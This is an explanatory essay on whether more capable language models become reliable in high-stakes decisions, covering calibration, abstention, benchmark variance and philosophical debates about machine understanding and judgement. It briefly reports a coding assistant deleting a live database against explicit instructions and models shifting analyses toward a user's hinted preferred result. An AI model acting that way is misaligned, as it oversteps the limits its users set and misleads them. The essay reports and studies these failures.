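# Does Greater Capability Make Language Models Reliable in High-Stakes Decisions?

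## The question and its basic terms

A large language model is a computer program that has learned statistical patterns from an enormous amount of text and uses them to produce new text. These models run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks with little human supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a database. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, lists medical misdiagnoses, mistakes in legal briefs and financial losses among the harms that their errors have already caused. Researchers disagree about whether such errors will fade as models become more capable, or whether reliability is a separate property that developers have to measure and improve separately.

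### How a language model is made

Development begins with pretraining, in which developers train a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by adjustable connections, to predict the next word in vast quantities of text. When a prediction is wrong, the training algorithm slightly changes the strength of the connections. After weeks or months of training on tens of thousands of specialised chips, the network can continue almost any passage plausibly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the text carries no labels for true and false. It contains only examples of fluent language, and the network learns to approximate their overall distribution.

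Post-training then turns this base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on selected examples. They reward outputs that human raters prefer and, on tasks such as mathematics and programming, answers that pass a correctness check. They have also trained recent models to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before answering, which brought large gains on difficult problems. Finally, they connect the model to other software, such as search, memory and filters for harmful content.

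Pretraining and post-training both affect which errors survive. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows consistent patterns, but a stranger's birthday can't be worked out that way, so a model that has not stored it can only guess or decline. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's article, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that pretraining leads to some errors even when the training text contains none. They argue that post-training fails to remove these errors partly because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model tuned to such tests does best by guessing.

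### Capability, reliability and stakes

A model's capability is the difficulty of the hardest tasks it can do at all. Developers usually report it as average accuracy on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems. A model that solves an olympiad problem once has shown the capability, even if it fails on the next attempt.

By late 2026, AI systems were capable enough to perform at gold-medal level in the world finals of university programming and to help mathematicians make computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested models on 544 elementary questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, arranged in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but on average they answered all four variants correctly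 four times each in only 85.8% of families. The exam overstates how often models fail ordinary easy questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. People working with pen and paper were right 90.8% of the time on the questions from which the families were developed.

Reliability is how far users can depend on a model's performance. It covers whether the model gives the same result when a prompt is repeated or reworded, whether users can foresee its failures, and whether the damage from those failures is limited. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give the example of an airline's customer-service agent that approves a refund request on three attempts out of five and refuses the identical request on the other two. Rewording a question can also change a model's answer. *Same Question, Different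 Answers* (2026) defines the "reliability gap" as the difference between the share of questions a model gets right in at least one wording and the share it gets right in all of them.

Engineers define reliability for particular conditions of use, which a benchmark score leaves out. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) defines it as the chance that a system will keep doing what its users need, without failing, in circumstances the assessor has specified. Reliability therefore depends on who is using the model and for what. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another, so two offices could have very different experiences of the same model.

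A high-stakes decision is one in which a wrong answer does far more harm than a right answer does good, or in which nobody can undo the result. Rabanser and colleagues cite a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, a failure that no number of routine tasks done well makes up for. Stakes can also be high in less dramatic work, such as interpreting leases. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) tests models on this task, in which the answer, the evidence offered for it and the decision to answer at all can each be wrong even when the other two are sound.

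### Confidence and abstention

Calibration and discrimination both describe how well a model's confidence tracks its success, and people easily confuse them. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its actual success rate, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as when a model reports 95% on the answers it gets right and 40% on those it gets wrong. A model that is right in 90 of 100 cases and reports 90% confidence in every case has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its user learns the average success rate but can't use the confidence to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

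Researchers usually measure discrimination by pairing each right answer with each wrong one and counting how often the right answer had the higher confidence. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) applied this measure to the hedging words that models use unprompted and found a score of 0.56. Hedges carried some information, since hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. But a reader who relied on hedges to spot wrong answers would have missed the 75.3% that had none.

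Abstention means declining to answer, or passing the case to someone else, instead of guessing. OpenAI gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Its o4-mini model abstained on 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older model scores slightly higher on accuracy, but per hundred questions it gave 49 more wrong answers and only two more right ones, which makes it the worse choice wherever errors are harmful. Simple arithmetic can show how harmful errors must be before abstaining is the better policy.

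### Why reliability might follow from capability

There are good reasons to expect capable models to be reliable. A model that is always right is also right each time a question is repeated, and it can claim complete certainty without misleading anyone. Rabanser and colleagues fully accept this point. The expectation also has some support from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025 and describes systems as generally more reliable than a year earlier, with fewer hallucinations (plausible but false statements). In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of their work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that a straight line through their own reliability scores would reach 100% in about three years.

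They do not expect accuracy to rise in a straight line. They expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%, and so on. For unattended, high-stakes work, they think accuracy would have to reach between 99.9% and 99.999% before the pattern of the remaining errors stopped mattering. A system that makes 1,000 decisions a day makes ten errors a day at 99% accuracy and one every hundred days at 99.999%. OpenAI adds that accuracy on real questions will never reach 100%, since some have no answer that anyone could determine from the information available.

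The argument from perfection therefore holds for a perfect model but has little bearing on today's models, which are imperfect. Two imperfect models can have the same accuracy and very different value.

### Two models that are right 90 times in 100

Suppose two models handle the same 100 prescriptions every day, and each gets 90 right. Model A gets the same ten wrong each day, and these can be identified beforehand because they are the ones for patients with kidney disease. Model B gets a different ten wrong each day, and nothing about the prescriptions indicates beforehand which ones those will be.

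A clinic can use Model A safely if a pharmacist handles every kidney patient, because the model gets the other 90 prescriptions right. With Model B, the pharmacist has no clue which prescriptions are wrong, so checking ten catches an average of one of the ten errors and misses nine. If the pharmacist checks *r* prescriptions out of 100, the average number of errors left is 10 × (1 − *r*/100). Checking half leaves an average of five. To guarantee that none remain, the pharmacist must check all 100, so the model saves the pharmacist no work.

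Rabanser and colleagues use a pair of models like this to answer the claim that capability makes reliability redundant. The example works only if Model A's failures are recognisable as well as constant. If the ten prescriptions had no common feature, the clinic would have to discover them one by one, and it could not tell whether Model A would fail on a new patient. The rule also assumes a certain mix of patients, since Model A would be wrong every time on a kidney ward.

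Model B's errors could still be caught if its confidence dropped on the prescriptions it was about to get wrong. The clinic could then refer the ten least confident answers, and this good discrimination would serve the same purpose as the kidney rule does for Model A. Running the model several times could also help. If each run had an independent 10% chance of error, a majority vote over three runs would cut the error rate to 2.8%, and a vote over five to about 0.9%, even if all the wrong runs gave the same answer. Voting doesn't help when the first run has already deleted the database, or when every run makes the same mistake.

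Real models fall somewhere between A and B. If every attempt in *Humanity's First Exam* had the same independent 3% chance of failure, the leading models would have passed all sixteen attempts in only about 61% of the question families. They did so in 85.8%, which means that their failures cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every run and half from questions that it failed only sometimes. But the questions that a model always fails are hard to identify. Among the top twelve models, failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on the similar questions in its family, and in most families with any failure, the model failed exactly one of the four questions. A rule that referred whole types of question to a person would therefore include many that the model gets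 right.

Models with similar average scores show such differences on other tests too. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared four models whose accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems differed by no more than 2.8 points, but the share of problems they solved reliably differed by as much as 11.1 points. Two small models from Meta, LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B, had almost the same average score on a test of general knowledge. Yet LLaMA-3, the older one, was 10.0 points ahead when the measure required repeated success and 9.3 points behind when one success was enough. A buyer looking only at the average could not have known which to choose. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the gap may be narrower in current ones.

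### Understanding, reliability and judgement

Discussions of these errors often treat three questions as one. The first is whether language models understand what they write, which concerns what happens inside them and what "understand" means. The second is whether greater capability makes models reliable, which concerns how the number and pattern of errors change as models improve. The third is whether models that gain knowledge also gain judgement. Knowledge here means the facts and rules a model can state when asked directly. Judgement means deciding which of those facts and rules bear on a particular case, how to weigh them, and when to ask, wait or decline. Philosophers and psychologists have their own theories of judgement.

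We could settle whether language models understand and still not know whether they are reliable. A pocket calculator understands nothing and gives the right sum every time. People understand simple puzzles and still make mistakes. A reviewer of the 50 human misses on the final questions of *Humanity's First Exam* attributed all of them to the person's own mistake, not to ambiguous wording. A lack of understanding might still explain why a model fails on unfamiliar cases, but that hypothesis needs evidence from the model's errors.

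More capable models can even be less reliable. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) gave models data to analyse and added hints about the result the user wanted. The models that were most accurate under neutral instructions were often the most likely to shift their estimates towards the hint, although the data had not changed. Perfect consistency would not establish good judgement either, since a model can give the same bad advice in every run and under every wording.

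Knowledge differs from judgement, and the difference is clearest when a question is incomplete. *Wrong with Confidence* included questions that left out what they referred to, so any model that answered had to pick a meaning. Those answers were wrong 52.0% of the time, and only 27 of 471 stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context first. More facts about the world would not have told the model what the user meant, so the sensible response was to ask. OpenAI gives an example where knowing less makes the judgement easier. A small model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows a little has to judge how likely its answer is to be right.

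### What different kinds of evidence can show

Philosophical argument can test whether a conclusion about understanding follows from how models are trained, but it cannot measure how often models make errors. Mathematical proofs can establish that certain errors must occur, and calculations can show when abstaining is better than answering. These results depend on stated assumptions, and only observation can show how closely real models meet them. Laboratory tests can isolate a cause by changing only one detail of a task, though the task is usually artificial. Comparisons across model generations show whether reliability has risen with capability, but rarely why, because successive models differ in training as well as size.

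Zhao distinguishes between two kinds of test, and the distinction applies to all tests of models. Some tests are designed to find faults and deliberately favour hard or suspicious cases. Others sample the work that a system will actually do to estimate how often it will fail. In a classic study of nine large IBM software products, about a third of the faults would each surface roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of those would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that surfaces every five years would prevent 0.2. *Humanity's First Exam* is a fault-finding test. It shows that weaknesses exist and how a model behaves around them, but a hospital cannot use it to estimate how many errors to expect in a month.

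Tests on consequential cases, such as patient histories or contracts, come closer to real high-stakes decisions, though whoever wrote up the case has already partly selected what matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a persistent "evaluation gap", in which test results before a model's release do not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in practice. Randomised trials address part of that gap by comparing people who work with a model to people who work without one. They can reveal both benefits and automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Records from deployed systems and surveys of users cover more real work than any trial, but they miss errors that nobody noticed and seldom show what would have happened without the model.

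## Philosophical arguments about whether text-trained models understand

Critics often say that language models make errors because they do not understand what they write. In *7 ways we're trusting AI too much*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at the University of Oxford, as saying that an AI "doesn't understand the world because it doesn't inhabit it". If she is right, and if handling unfamiliar cases reliably requires understanding, then greater capability will not make models reliable. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether computers understand, partly because the word "understand" has at least four meanings.

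### Four senses of "understand"

A nurse who reads an instruction about the blood thinner warfarin can understand it in four senses. The nurse is aware of what the instruction means, which is conscious grasp. The nurse's word "warfarin" picks out a real drug, a connection that philosophers call reference or grounding. The nurse may also have an internal model of how the parts of the subject affect one another, and can use it to work out what will happen to a patient whose liver breaks the drug down slowly, even if no textbook describes that patient. The nurse can also answer questions about warfarin correctly and follow instructions about it, which is competent use.

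One of these abilities can exist without another. A student who has memorised exam answers shows some competent use without much of an internal model. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, drop the word "understanding" to avoid merely verbal disputes. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) keeps the word, but its framework defines it differently depending on which questions a system has to answer and what explanations it has to give.

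### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that computers do not understand comes from the philosopher John Searle. His paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) responded to a program by Roger Schank of Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man is served a burned hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Programs of this kind could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story never says so. Some researchers concluded that such a program literally understood the story.

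Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with sheets of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules identify characters only by shape and tell him which ones to hand out in response to those that come in. Unknown to him, the people outside call the incoming sheets "stories" and "questions" and his responses "answers". Eventually the rules are so good, and he follows them so well, that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since he does everything a computer does when running the program, Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. He meant this to cover every possible program, so the rules could just as well be the arithmetic of a modern neural network.

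Researchers at Berkeley gave the systems reply, which holds that Searle is only one part of the room and that the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be entirely inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. A defender can insist that two systems now share one head and that one of them understands Chinese. Searle replied that this system knows only that one squiggle follows another. He added that by the same reasoning his stomach would understand things too, because digestion can be described as information processing.

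Both sides agree that the system's answers are perfect, so the answers can't settle whether it understands. Searle accused his critics of simply assuming that it does, and they can accuse him of assuming the opposite. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) concludes more modestly that Searle set the task of explaining how a system could understand Chinese when the part that manipulates the symbols does not. Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine. He held that an artificial machine could think too if it duplicated the brain's causal powers, but not merely by running a program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes the wider conclusion as the view that minds result from biological processes, which computers can at best simulate.

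Researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle answered that the camera's signals would reach him as more symbols, which he would manipulate without knowing where they came from. This raises the question of what could connect a symbol to the thing it stands for.

### Symbol grounding

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made this question central to the debate and named it the symbol grounding problem. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes him asking how the meaning of a system's symbols could be the system's own, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compared a computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Looking up a word leads only to other words, so the learner can't find out what any of them mean without some source outside the dictionary.

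Harnad thought that sensory representations could ground words in the things they refer to. Some would preserve the shape of things as the senses receive them, and others would pick out the features that members of a category share. A system that could recognise horses and stripes this way could learn the word "zebra" from a description alone. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad says that ChatGPT lacks this direct grounding, yet performs surprisingly well.

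Language models represent words as vectors, long lists of numbers. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that the difficulty remains, because the numbers record only how words occur with other words. They distinguish five connections that researchers have called grounding. A word can be tied to a thing in the world, to sensory and motor representations, to other words, to an interpretation that two speakers share, or to a store of facts. They argue that only a tie to the world solves the problem, because the other four link one representation to another. By this argument, Harnad's solution also falls short, since a mental image of a horse needs a connection to horses just as much as the word does. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) also examines how vectors could be about anything, and argues that fluent language alone does not settle the question.

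### The octopus and the stochastic parrot

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, send each other messages along an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering the islanders itself. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which concerns something outside language. They argue that the octopus can never learn what the messages mean, however many it intercepts, because it has seen only their form.

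Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller expected the lack of meaning to show. If an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult, they predicted, the octopus would fail, because it has never come across the objects involved. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, so they retell the story with an octopus that the islanders might never notice. The difference is crucial for reliability. In the original story, lack of meaning makes the octopus fail in new situations. In the retold one, the octopus lacks meaning and answers as sensibly as a person. (A plausible answer need not describe a catapult that works, which an islander would discover only by building it.)

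In 2021, Bender, Gebru and colleagues gave the same line of criticism its best-known name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of ever larger language models. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the criticism as the claim that models join linguistic forms according to probabilistic patterns, without reference to meaning. On this view, readers find meaning in the text because they are used to finding it in what people write.

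*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that the stochastic parrot charge is refuted under some interpretations and valid under others, and that nobody ever defined it clearly. The post also reports that Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the stochastic parrots paper, has since said that "AI systems" do not count as stochastic parrots. In *polly wants a better argument*, the blogger segyges objects that every major frontier model since at least GPT-4 has learned from images or other material besides text, so an argument about systems trained only on text no longer applies to them. Searle would presumably answer as he answered the robot reply, since images also reach a model as numbers. The stochastic parrot description still fits pretraining better than post-training, in which developers also reward accurate answers.

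### Meaning as conceptual role

The octopus story depends on the assumption that a word gets its meaning from what it refers to. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject this assumption in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. "Justice" is meaningful although there is no object to point at, and people understand "perpetual motion machine" although none can exist. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" does not depend on any particular sort of object. People would still call something a stamp if it were made of clear glass or existed only online, because someone pays for it to have a letter delivered. Piantadosi and Hill favour conceptual role theory, which holds that a word's meaning lies mainly in relations between concepts, such as those linking stamps to payment and letters.

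A model could learn such relations from text because people's concepts shaped the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, which gravity produces. They conclude that researchers can't tell whether a model has meanings by looking at its training data or the fact that it predicts words, and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. They concede that the octopus could not pick out a coconut, and that reference is part of what some words mean. But they think the octopus knows part of what "coconut" means, just as people who don't know the chemical formula of water still know a great deal about water.

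Coelho Mollo and Millière object that indefinitely many networks of concepts could be equally coherent, so something else must tie a network to the actual world. In practice, a set of statements about a drug can be coherent and still be entirely wrong. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) rejects the theory more firmly. Humans regularly move from mentioning a sentence to using it to make a claim about the world, a step called disquotation. A model can print "Paris is the capital of France", but on this account only the reader turns the words into a claim about Paris.

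Conceptual role theory is nevertheless the most relevant of these views to high-stakes decisions. A system that correctly relates "kidney", "drug" and "dose" has at least part of an internal model of the subject, even if its words refer to nothing.

### Meaning through a causal history

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that meaning requires a connection to the world and argue that language models can have one. They take two conditions from theories of how brain states represent things. An internal state has to carry information about something, as smoke carries information about fire, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state for carrying that information. The second condition makes error possible. A brain cell that evolved to detect edges misrepresents the scene if it fires when no edge is there, but smoke cannot misrepresent anything because it was not selected to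 carry information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that text satisfies the condition about information because people who live in the world wrote it. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can talk about it because they learned of it from others, and a language model is one more link in that chain of testimony. Training on human feedback can satisfy the condition about selection. People rank a model's answers by standards that include truthfulness, and training strengthens the internal states that produced the better answers. If those states helped because they tracked the facts, tracking the facts has become their function. In a post written after the final version of the paper appeared in February 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that training on prediction alone may sometimes be enough. For example, a model that predicts moves in a board game may come to track the position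 of the pieces because doing so improves its predictions.

Cojocariu (2026), a master's student in philosophy at the University of Bucharest, argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that a model only borrows its connection to the world from the people who rate its answers. Cojocariu contrasts the model with a frog, whose detectors evolution tied to actual flies because frogs that strike at shadows go hungry. Feedback training instead selects for language that people find adequate. A child knows cats by sight and touch before learning the word "cat", and no amount of text can supply that experience.

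Training on human ratings does have the weakness described in the objection, because raters who believe a falsehood will reward it. The objection applies less well to programming, where developers can run a model's code and reward the model only if the code works. Cojocariu could still answer that passing such a test involves no experience of anything. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the 2026 post, raised the opposite worry that the two conditions may be too easy to meet. Engineers also tune ordinary industrial controllers until the controllers' internal states guide them successfully, and hardly anyone thinks those controllers understand what they are doing.

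Coelho Mollo and Millière say they are not claiming that language models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. *Understanding AI* (2024) goes further and concludes that models already understand the language they generate, at least in an elementary sense.

### More than one kind of understanding

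Another response is that there may be more than one kind of understanding. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) describe human understanding as based on compact mental models of causes. Astronomy, for example, moved from Ptolemy's elaborate system of circles, which predicted the planets' movements, to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's explanation of those movements through gravity. Language models instead absorb statistical patterns on a scale that no person could match. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that succeeding this way might count as a new, nonhuman form of understanding. They expect it to suit problems that draw on huge amounts of recorded knowledge, and human understanding to suit problems with little data and clear causes.

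A weakness of the proposal is that the word "understanding" will explain nothing if every success counts as understanding of some kind. But the proposal does draw attention to what a particular decision requires. Recognising a common illness from thousands of similar records is a different problem from treating the first patients in an outbreak of a new disease. Mitchell and Krakauer wrote when the debate was about GPT-3 and the first ChatGPT, so their description of what models lacked may no longer hold.

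Philosophers have come no closer to agreement since then. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues for the claim in its title, while *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for signs of understanding in the models' internal mechanisms. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) considers the question secondary because it locates meaning in the people who receive a model's words. This last view fits high-stakes work in one respect, since a pharmacist who reads "10 mg" may act on it, and the patient will be helped or harmed whether or not the model meant anything.

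### From lack of understanding to unreliability

Suppose the sceptics are right that models do not understand. To reach a conclusion about dependability, they need a longer argument:

1. Language models do not understand.
2. Dependable action in unfamiliar cases requires understanding.
3. Greater capability does not bring understanding.
4. Therefore greater capability cannot make language models dependable in unfamiliar cases.

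Arguments against using language models because they lack understanding often leave the premise about capability unstated. Bender (2023), for example, argued in a lecture at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto that language models have almost no appropriate uses, partly because they only mimic language use, without understanding. Her other reasons included bias and misleading fluency.

The argument works only if "understanding" has the same meaning throughout. If it means conscious grasp, the Chinese room supports premise 1 but counts against premise 2. Searle stipulates that the man in the room answers as well as a native speaker, even though he understands no Chinese. Anyone who uses the story to show that models do not understand therefore accepts that a system could answer perfectly without conscious grasp. The story does not show that anyone could actually write the rules the man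 follows.

Grounding doesn't guarantee accuracy either, as Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge in a footnote. Animals' internal states are about the world, yet animals still misrepresent it, particularly when the stakes are high. Prey often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does little harm and a missed predator may be fatal. Still, a model with no connection to the world can make errors when the text it receives is wrong. If a chart gives the wrong weight for a patient, a nurse may notice by looking at the patient, but a model that receives only the chart can't check. A camera or a set of scales would help with that problem, regardless of how the debate about meaning is resolved.

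If understanding means competent use, premise 2 is true almost by definition, since acting dependably in unfamiliar cases is a form of competence. But premise 1 then becomes a claim about how well models perform, which no thought experiment can establish. *Understanding Understanding* describes how Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis catalogue language models' mistakes as signs that they lack understanding, and Mitchell and Krakauer treat unpredictable errors in AI systems as key indicators of the same lack. That inference may be reasonable, but it would be circular to then explain the same errors by the lack of understanding, and predicting that they will persist in better models requires separate evidence.

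A pocket calculator is the obvious counterexample to premise 2, because it is reliable without understanding anything. But its designers understood arithmetic, and the rules they built into it cover every sum a user can enter. If a user enters a dose in milligrams instead of micrograms, the calculator will do the arithmetic correctly but will not catch the mistake. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. It too would be limited, because it could handle only the conversations the table covered. Hospitals and courts regularly face cases that no designer listed in advance, and neither example shows that a system could handle those without understanding.

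People make mistakes even in subjects they understand, so models could acquire understanding and still not be dependable. This does not refute premise 2, which is that understanding is necessary for dependability, not that it is sufficient.

Premise 3 is plausible if understanding requires a living body or a brain's causal powers, since training on more text provides neither. If understanding means having an internal model, whether the premise is true is an open empirical question. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether larger language models form better concepts, and Piantadosi and Hill argue that we could settle what the models have learned only by examining their internal states. The argument therefore does not prove that capability can never make models reliable.

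### What remains if understanding means an internal model

A more limited version of the argument still holds. Suppose that nearly every text about a certain drug gives the dose as 10 mg. A language model that learned only this association would recommend 10 mg to almost everyone, and would almost always be right. A second model that also represented how the kidneys clear the drug from the blood would recommend less for a patient with failing kidneys, even if its training text never described that patient's combination of illnesses. The two models could score almost the same on a test of ordinary patients, but they would differ on the rare patients for whom the usual dose could be dangerous.

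A language model that relies on associations from familiar cases is likely to fail when those associations no longer hold, and a higher average score is weak evidence that it has stopped relying on them. A model may rely on them when reasoning about kidney disease but not when playing chess. Further training might also replace them with a better internal model of the subject. Researchers can check for this in the laboratory by changing a case in ways that break the usual associations.

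A language model with a good internal model of how kidneys work could still be unreliable. It might give different answers on different runs, guess when it should decline to answer, or shift its answer towards what the user hopes to hear. A gap in its knowledge also need not cause harm, because a system that detects an unfamiliar case can pass it to a person. Piantadosi and Hill cite evidence that models are increasingly able to estimate how likely they are to answer a question correctly, which would help them detect such cases.

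Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest in their 2026 post that, because models learn so differently from people, their internal states may track features of the world that do not match human concepts. Such a model might apply its knowledge to new cases very successfully and still fail on some that seem easy to a person. Doctors or lawyers who used it could not predict its failures from what they find difficult themselves, so they would have to learn from its record where it goes wrong.

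## The distinction between having knowledge and judging a case

Philosophers have long distinguished between knowing a subject and judging well in a particular case. A doctor can know everything a textbook says about a disease and still fail to recognise it in a patient. If language models can fail in the same way, a hospital can't conclude from a model's high score on a medical exam that the model will give patients good advice.

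### Aristotle on practical wisdom

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle distinguished scientific knowledge from practical wisdom. Scientific knowledge concerns things that could not be otherwise, such as the truths of geometry, and can be proved and taught. Practical wisdom is the ability to deliberate well about what to do.

People always act in particular circumstances, so practical wisdom requires more than general truths. Someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, will not make anyone healthy, while someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome has a better chance. Aristotle therefore described two ways deliberation can go wrong. A person may not know that all heavy water is bad, or may know it but fail to see that the water in front of them is heavy.

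Aristotle observed that young people can become excellent mathematicians but not practically wise, because practical wisdom requires familiarity with particular cases, which takes time to gain. A language model that proved theorems but gave poor advice about patients would fit this pattern, except that it has read about far more patients than any doctor will meet. The comparison therefore depends on whether reading about cases counts as experience of them.

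A good result does not prove good deliberation. Aristotle pointed out that people can reach the right action from a false premise, and that a clever person with a bad aim can calculate correctly and do great harm.

### Kant's regress

Immanuel Kant explained in *On the Common Saying* (1793) why no set of rules can be complete. Take the rule "Send anyone on warfarin who has injured their head for an urgent brain scan", which makes sense because warfarin increases the risk of bleeding inside the skull. A doctor sees a woman on warfarin who fell while alone.

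1. The doctor has to decide whether her fall counts as a head injury, and the rule does not settle that.
2. The hospital adds a second rule, which is to treat an unwitnessed fall as a head injury if there is any sign of a blow.
3. The doctor now has to decide whether a faint bruise above the woman's ear is a sign of a blow or an older mark.
4. The hospital adds a third rule about the colour of bruises, and the doctor has to decide what colour this one is.

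Every rule is general, so a doctor still has to decide whether it covers a particular patient. If applying a rule always required another rule, the doctor would need infinitely many rules and could never act. Doctors do act, so at some point they must apply a rule without consulting a further one. Kant called this ability judgement. He thought a lack of it explained why some physicians and lawyers do well in their studies but are at a loss when asked for an expert opinion.

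In *Reflections of Reason*, Dunn (2023) illustrates this distinction with a doctor who has the concept of typhoid but can't diagnose a patient who has it. Kant believed that people could sharpen their judgement through practice but could not learn it from instruction. Dunn also explains that Kant recognised a second use of judgement, in which a person has a case and must look for a concept that fits it. Doctors who see the first patients with a new disease are in this position.

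Extra rules are still useful despite the regress, since the rule about signs of a blow would settle many falls. The regress also does not prove that only a mind can apply a rule without consulting another, because a thermostat turns on the heating below 18°C without a further rule about what counts as 18°C. Kant's argument establishes that applying rules requires something besides explicit rules, but leaves open what that is.

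### Ryle on knowing how

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, used a similar regress against the idea that acting intelligently means thinking of the right truths and then acting on them. Ryle imagined a clever chess player who teaches a weak opponent every rule and maxim of the game. The opponent memorises them all but still plays badly because he doesn't see which maxim suits the position or how to apply it. More maxims would not help, since he would have to apply those intelligently too.

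Ryle gives another example, adapted from Lewis Carroll, of a pupil who understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows from the premises. The teacher adds a further statement, that if the premises are true then the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows, and adding more statements of the same kind doesn't help. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference means being able to reason according to it.

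Kant thought that a separate act of judgement had to connect theory with practice. Ryle rejected this because that act would itself have to be intelligent, which would raise the same problem again. A good chess player shows intelligence in the moves themselves, not in a separate step of thinking before each one. By this argument, asking a language model to state a rule is a poor test of whether it can use the rule, and researchers have since looked for models that define a concept correctly but misapply it. A model can also write the right rule in its chain of thought and then apply it badly.

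### The reply that knowing how is a kind of knowing that

Stanley and Williamson (2001) deny in *Knowing How* that there are two fundamentally different kinds of knowledge. On their account, a woman who knows how to ride a bicycle knows a fact about some way of riding, namely that it is a way for her to ride.

This view has an answer to Ryle's regress, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out. The regress arises only if people must consider a fact before they can use it. But people leaving a room turn the doorknob without first telling themselves that this will open the door. In *Know How*, Stanley (2011) therefore rejects the idea that factual knowledge is for contemplation and has no direct part in action.

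A swimming lesson is a harder case for the theory. An instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner knows this fact but would still sink. Defenders reply that the beginner does not know it in a practical way. Critics suspect that knowing a fact "in a practical way" just means knowing how, which would make the explanation circular. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to make the idea of a practical way of knowing precise by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps small enough for the system to carry out.

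Bzdak (2008), in *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, objects that Henry M., a famous patient whose brain damage left him with amnesia, could learn and retain new skills but not new facts. The case suggests that people can acquire skills separately from factual knowledge, though a language model might acquire them quite differently. In a later paper, *Skill* (2017), Stanley and Williamson themselves emphasise that knowledge depends on skill. For example, a scientist uses skill at assessing theories to know that one theory is better than another.

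Another version of the regress comes closest to the problem of judging a case. Someone who knows many maxims can choose well or badly which one to apply, even without deliberate thought. Defenders of Stanley and Williamson's theory can answer that a good choice is evidence of knowing how, not a separate act that this knowledge has to guide.

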